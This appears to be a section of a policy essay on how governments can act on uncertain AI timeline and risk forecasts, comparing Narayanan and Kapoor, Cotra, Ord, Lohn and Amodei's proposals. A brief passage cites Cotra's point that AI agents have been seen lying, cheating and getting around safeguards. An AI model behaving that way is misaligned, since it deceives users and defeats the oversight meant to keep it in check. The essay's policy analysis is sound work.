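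People who name a year also lose their audience's trust when it passes. Ord observes that most readers treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining. He expects some complaints in 2027, because so many news outlets reported the AI 2027 scenario as a precise prediction. People might then take a later warning less seriously, even if it has better evidence.

Covid-19 is an example of the opposite mistake. According to the Institute for Progress, one of the earliest warnings came from an anonymous user of Metaculus, when many public health experts and journalists were ignoring the risk or playing it down. A government that had listened would have had more time to prepare. But this warning is famous because it was right, and anonymous people on the internet also issue many that come to nothing.

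The slowest preparations for AI may be administrative. RAND's reviewers think that better unemployment insurance, retraining schemes and benefits that workers keep between jobs would take years of legislation and planning. If AI replaced many office workers within a year or two, a government that had waited for unemployment to rise before starting would have none of these ready.

Uncertainty isn't a good reason to wait either. Ord illustrates the mistake with an imagined mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as usual because the experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt.

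### The case against using such numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that officials shouldn't use any estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin by arguing that a government owes an explanation to the people it restricts. If it stopped companies from releasing AI models openly, it would have to explain why those who benefit from open models should give them up. Giving a probability would not be enough. If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence.

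One kind of evidence for a forecast is past cases, such as the accidents of similar drivers that insurers use to estimate a driver's risk. As far as anyone knows, no species has ever built a superintelligence, so forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution instead. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither shows whether people can build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

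A reliable theory can also support a forecast. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and a quarter of superforecasters gave a figure close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found much the same speculation anyone might offer.

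A good track record is weak evidence that someone can forecast such rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that reliably showing she was the worse forecaster would take about a hundred million scored forecasts, or about a trillion under another common scoring method.

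They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People are more likely to study AI if they think it will transform the world, and more likely to take up forecasting if they worry about extinction. Under one common scoring method, a forecaster who gives a zero chance to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so a forecaster who is unsure is safer rounding up.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader objected in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, they cannot be confident that restrictions would probably increase it. The reader also thought that policies ought to help if the risk is high.

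The objection is fair. The authors' best defence is that anyone who wants to limit other people's freedom bears the burden of proof. That is a political principle, which people can accept or reject whatever they think of forecasting.

### Which premises apply to dates

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think forecasting AI milestones is more achievable, and that success at it is evidence of skill. Because the probabilities are not tiny, a track record can separate good forecasters from bad ones much faster. Suppose one forecaster says 20% on every question, another says 50%, and one of them is right about the probabilities. After about 15 unrelated questions, the results would typically favour the better forecaster by around 20 to one. Questions about AI are seldom unrelated, so in practice it would take more than 15, but far fewer than a hundred million.

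Most groups of forecasters have underestimated AI progress since 2022, so a reader who suspected bias and moved the forecast dates later to correct for it would usually have made them less accurate.

The lack of past cases is a bigger problem for forecasts of AGI than for forecasts of next year's benchmark scores, which can draw on earlier scores. The lack of a theory is nearly as serious for timeline forecasts as for forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of a weak theory is an assumption used in timeline forecasts, that AGI would need about as much computation as the human brain. The time-horizon models have a similar weakness, because nobody knows how quickly the doubling times should shrink.

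Dated forecasts are also hard to use because a milestone exact enough to score is often not the one a government cares about. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, over 1,300 Metaculus forecasters together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The site defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy, because passing exams doesn't show that AI can replace workers. AI has since proved famous theorems without replacing AI researchers, which supports their view.

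The demand for an explanation applies in full to any law that would ban a line of research because of a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2028. It applies less to measures that impose little burden. Narayanan and Kapoor say that satisfying every reasonable person matters less when the government is only preparing for economic disruption.

### Cotra's reply

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the report on biological anchors, replied two years later in *Science and speculation* (2026). She strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger but has more sympathy for their standards of evidence than do most people who share her fears.

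Cotra compares science to a court. Judges exclude rumours about where a defendant was, even though a perfect reasoner would find them useful, because real people have biases and conflicts of interest. Scientists insist on peer review and repeatable experiments for similar reasons. She guesses that if officials felt freer to act on weaker evidence, they would be much more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful rules for AI.

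But strict standards take a long time to meet. Svante Arrhenius first estimated how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet in 1896. Cotra estimates that scientists took about another 80 years to reach a consensus, and the UN's climate panel didn't publish its first assessment until 1990. She thinks that holding claims about AI to such strict standards has "a serious chance of getting us killed". Her example of the problem is METR's first trial with programmers, whose result soon went out of date.

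Cotra hopes that scientists can reach agreement about AI much faster. They already have thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards, and better AI keeps producing more. She doesn't expect evidence as solid as the evidence that smoking causes cancer, but she thinks there is a chance of enough agreement to support serious technical standards in time. A reader rightly asked how large that chance is, but the essay gives no figure.

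Arrhenius is also a convenient example, because he turned out to be on the right track. Many other scientists speculated in the 1890s and were wrong. His case is good evidence that a consensus can come late, but not that officials should believe early speculation.

Neither side quite tells an official what to do before there is a consensus, but Cotra's comparison with courts suggests an answer. Police need less evidence to search a house than a jury needs to convict its owner. Similarly, a government could hire people who can test AI systems on the basis of a credible forecast, but require much more evidence before banning anything. This fits what Narayanan and Kapoor say about cheaper measures, and it would sacrifice little of the speed Cotra wants.

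### When the choice of expert matters

In an earlier example, a ministry could spend €1 million on a plan to prevent a €20 million loss, which was worthwhile if the loss had a probability above 5%. Suppose a loss of the same size would follow from an intelligence explosion before 2029, to which Erdil gives about 20% and Kokotajlo about 50%. The plan's expected savings are €4 million on Erdil's figure and €10 million on Kokotajlo's. Both exceed the plan's cost, so the official doesn't need to know which of them is the better forecaster.

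If the plan costs €7 million, the threshold rises to 7/20, or 35%. The official would lose an expected €3 million by following Kokotajlo's advice if Erdil's 20% is right, and would forgo an expected €3 million by following Erdil's if Kokotajlo's 50% is right. Averaging the two forecasts doesn't help her, because their average is 35%, where acting and not acting are equally good.

She can use the same numbers to work out how much to pay to learn whose probability is right. If she trusts the two men equally, then with that information she would buy the €7 million plan half the time, gaining €3 million on average when she did, and otherwise do nothing. The information is therefore worth up to €1.5 million. For the €1 million plan it would be worth nothing, since she would buy the plan whatever she learned.

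This calculation assumes that the plan will work. If the plan has only a 50% chance of working, the thresholds double to 10% and 70%. Both men should then support the cheap plan, but Erdil, and probably Kokotajlo, should oppose the expensive one. The calculation also leaves out who pays, who benefits, and whether the official could wait a year and decide with better evidence.

The calculation also takes the size of the loss as given. If the loss were €20 billion, the €7 million plan would be worth buying at any probability above 0.035%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance that God exists is supposed to justify belief because the stakes are infinite. If the estimated loss is large enough, the probability hardly matters, and the official is in effect deferring to whoever made the estimate.

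Finally, a government needs to know how much its own action would change the outcome. As RAND's reviewers point out, a government that knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would make it less likely. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of somebody who puts the risk from an asteroid near zero because people would deflect any they saw coming. It would be foolish to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. A world without any precautions is harder to imagine for AI, because companies already try to make their products controllable in order to sell them.

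Forecasters can help by giving conditional figures, such as the chance of an accident with and without mandatory testing. Sometimes an explanation is more useful than any figure. Dominic Cummings, who advised the British prime minister during the pandemic, reportedly said that some of the most useful material he received was a general account of what was going on, rather than forecasts. The account helped decision-makers think about what they could do and what would follow.

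### Plans for a range of dates

An official choosing between doing nothing and a €7 million plan needs to know whom to believe, but a third option may remove that need. Suppose a modest plan costs €1 million and prevents half of the €20 million loss.

| Total cost in millions of euros | If AI arrives early | If it doesn't | Average at 20% | Average at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
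| Modest plan | 11 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Full plan | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The modest plan costs the least at any probability between 10% and 60%, so it is the best choice whether one uses Erdil's figure or Kokotajlo's. In cases like this, looking for better plans may be a better use of time than comparing forecasters.

The modest plan also has the smallest maximum regret. The most the official could later wish she had saved is €4 million, compared with €7 million under the full plan and €13 million if she does nothing. Choosing a plan this way is appealing because it requires no probabilities, but in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a conversation with Rob Wiblin, Ord counts minimising regret, rather than maximising impact, among the common mistakes. The rule would still favour the modest plan if early AI were 3% likely, when doing nothing is cheaper on average, or 90% likely, when the full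 plan is. It is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the probability, but almost everyone knows something about it.

RAND's reviewers recommend that governments hire technical experts, learn to evaluate AI systems and track what those systems can do, because these steps would be useful whether AGI came in 2030 or 2050. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) also proposes public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out, which would help even against attackers who don't use AI.

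Some campaigners make the same claim for an indefinite pause, because their case for it doesn't depend on a date. But the date affects how much a pause would hold back useful technology. If it began 30 years before AI became dangerous, it would delay that technology for 30 years. Even sensible preparations may come too late, and RAND's reviewers admit that many of the measures they recommend would not be ready if the earliest credible dates are right.

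### Ranges, and what forecasters don't know

Ord thinks people should plan for a broad range of dates instead of picking one. In March 2026, his own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away. He calculated that one of Kokotajlo's published forecasts gave a 28% chance of AI matching top experts during the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. The next term is the most likely, but a government that planned only for that term would have about a two-in-three chance of being unprepared.

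Ord was asked how to explain this to people who don't think in distributions. He suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. This is less memorable than "2027", but it won't be proved wrong if AI hasn't arrived by the start of 2028.

A government can't decide how to divide its effort from a broad range of dates alone. One forecaster replied to Ord that most people should still concentrate on early dates, because work aimed at them usually remains useful if AI comes later, whereas work aimed at later dates is less often useful if AI comes early. Ord agrees that governments should do more to prepare for AI arriving early. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a new research field.

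In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), who works at a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, proposes that officials also ask forecasters how much they don't know. Lohn gives the example of estimating the chance of rolling a star on a six-sided die when you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

You have seen a star on one of the six sides, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. You have seen that two sides are blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. A third of the sides you have seen have stars, so you might estimate the probability at 1/3. Belief and Plausibility differ because you haven't seen the other three sides.

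The distinction can reveal what two forecasters disagree about. Suppose Erdil and Kokotajlo both put the evidence for an early intelligence explosion at 10%, but Erdil put the evidence against it at 40% and Kokotajlo put it at 10%. Lohn's formula divides the evidence for by the sum of the evidence for and against, which gives a probability of 10/50, or 20%, for Erdil and 10/20, or 50%, for Kokotajlo. Neither has given such figures, but if these were their views, an official would learn that they agreed about the case for an explosion and could focus on the case against.

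Lohn's methods for combining experts are less convincing. In one example, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32%. If they are certain that the rest of the time there will be no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used to combine them. Lohn accepts that this variation is an important shortcoming. His practical advice doesn't depend on these methods, because he only asks officials to consider, along with the usual question about probability, how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

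### Rules that depend on what AI can do

Governments can also wait to act until AI shows a particular ability. RAND's reviewers suggest officials reconsider their plans if, for instance, AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or automates more than half of AI research. They think governments should base security measures on what AI can do in tests, and base help for workers on what happens to jobs and wages.

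Observed abilities seem to persuade politicians. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support an AI bill that would override state laws. According to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, Representative Lori Trahan eventually joined him on a federal safety bill. She wrote that the announcement of the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her.

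Dario Amodei's proposals have changed in a similar way. In 2025 Anthropic mostly supported laws requiring companies to disclose information. By June 2026 Amodei wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and that it was time for binding regulation like that for aircraft.

But if a government waits until AI can do tasks that take a person a week before it starts drafting a law, AI will have improved further by the time the law comes into force. If that takes 18 months, and the length of task AI can do doubles every four and a half months, AI will be able to do 16-week tasks by then. It would be better to pass the law early and write the ability into it as a trigger. RAND's reviewers are wary of fully automatic triggers, though, because it is hard to say in advance which abilities will matter. AI has already passed professional exams that once seemed like obvious thresholds, and no single result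 changed policy dramatically.

Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November 2026, comes close to a law of this kind. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators employee-like access. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and control the pace of the most advanced development. None of these five measures depends on AGI arriving in a particular year. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

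The limit on self-improvement shows why such rules depend less on trusting a forecast. A company would have to wait before using a much stronger new model to help develop the next one. The wait would slow the company's research only slightly if AI contributes little to it, and much more if AI is speeding it up enormously, which is when the government would want a delay. Legislators don't have to decide beforehand which is the case.

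Policymakers have to decide how long the wait should be. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, notes that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted only 14. Amodei has said that Anthropic's wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day wait almost laughable. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes that once AI begins to improve itself rapidly, six more generations of Anthropic's models might be enough to reach a decisive level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The real delay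 would be shorter, since researchers could keep working with the older models. The rule reduces the need for a forecast but doesn't remove it, because choosing a long enough wait still requires a view of how fast AI will improve.

The outline is a long way from becoming law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic, and some critics doubt Amodei's motives. Even if Congress passed the outline unchanged, someone would have to judge whether a model was much stronger than the last one and whether it was dangerous.

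Judging whether a model is dangerous enough to block can be nearly as hard as forecasting. In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill of Anthropic's. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No test can measure this directly, so an evaluator would have to estimate the chance of a rare disaster from few past cases, and nearly all of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections would apply again.

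Companies can also distort the measurements. RAND's reviewers note that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public leaderboard, and that OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and could see most of its problems. Anthropic's framework would require developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would also set up a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies can't choose the most lenient.

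An official who relies on evaluators is still deferring to experts, but she can check their work more easily than she can check a forecaster's. If she doubts a test result, she can ask a second team to test the same model next month, whereas nobody can test a forecast for 2035 until 2035. But the second team needs access to the model and the company's records, so another evaluator could properly check METR's October report on Anthropic only if Anthropic gave it that access.
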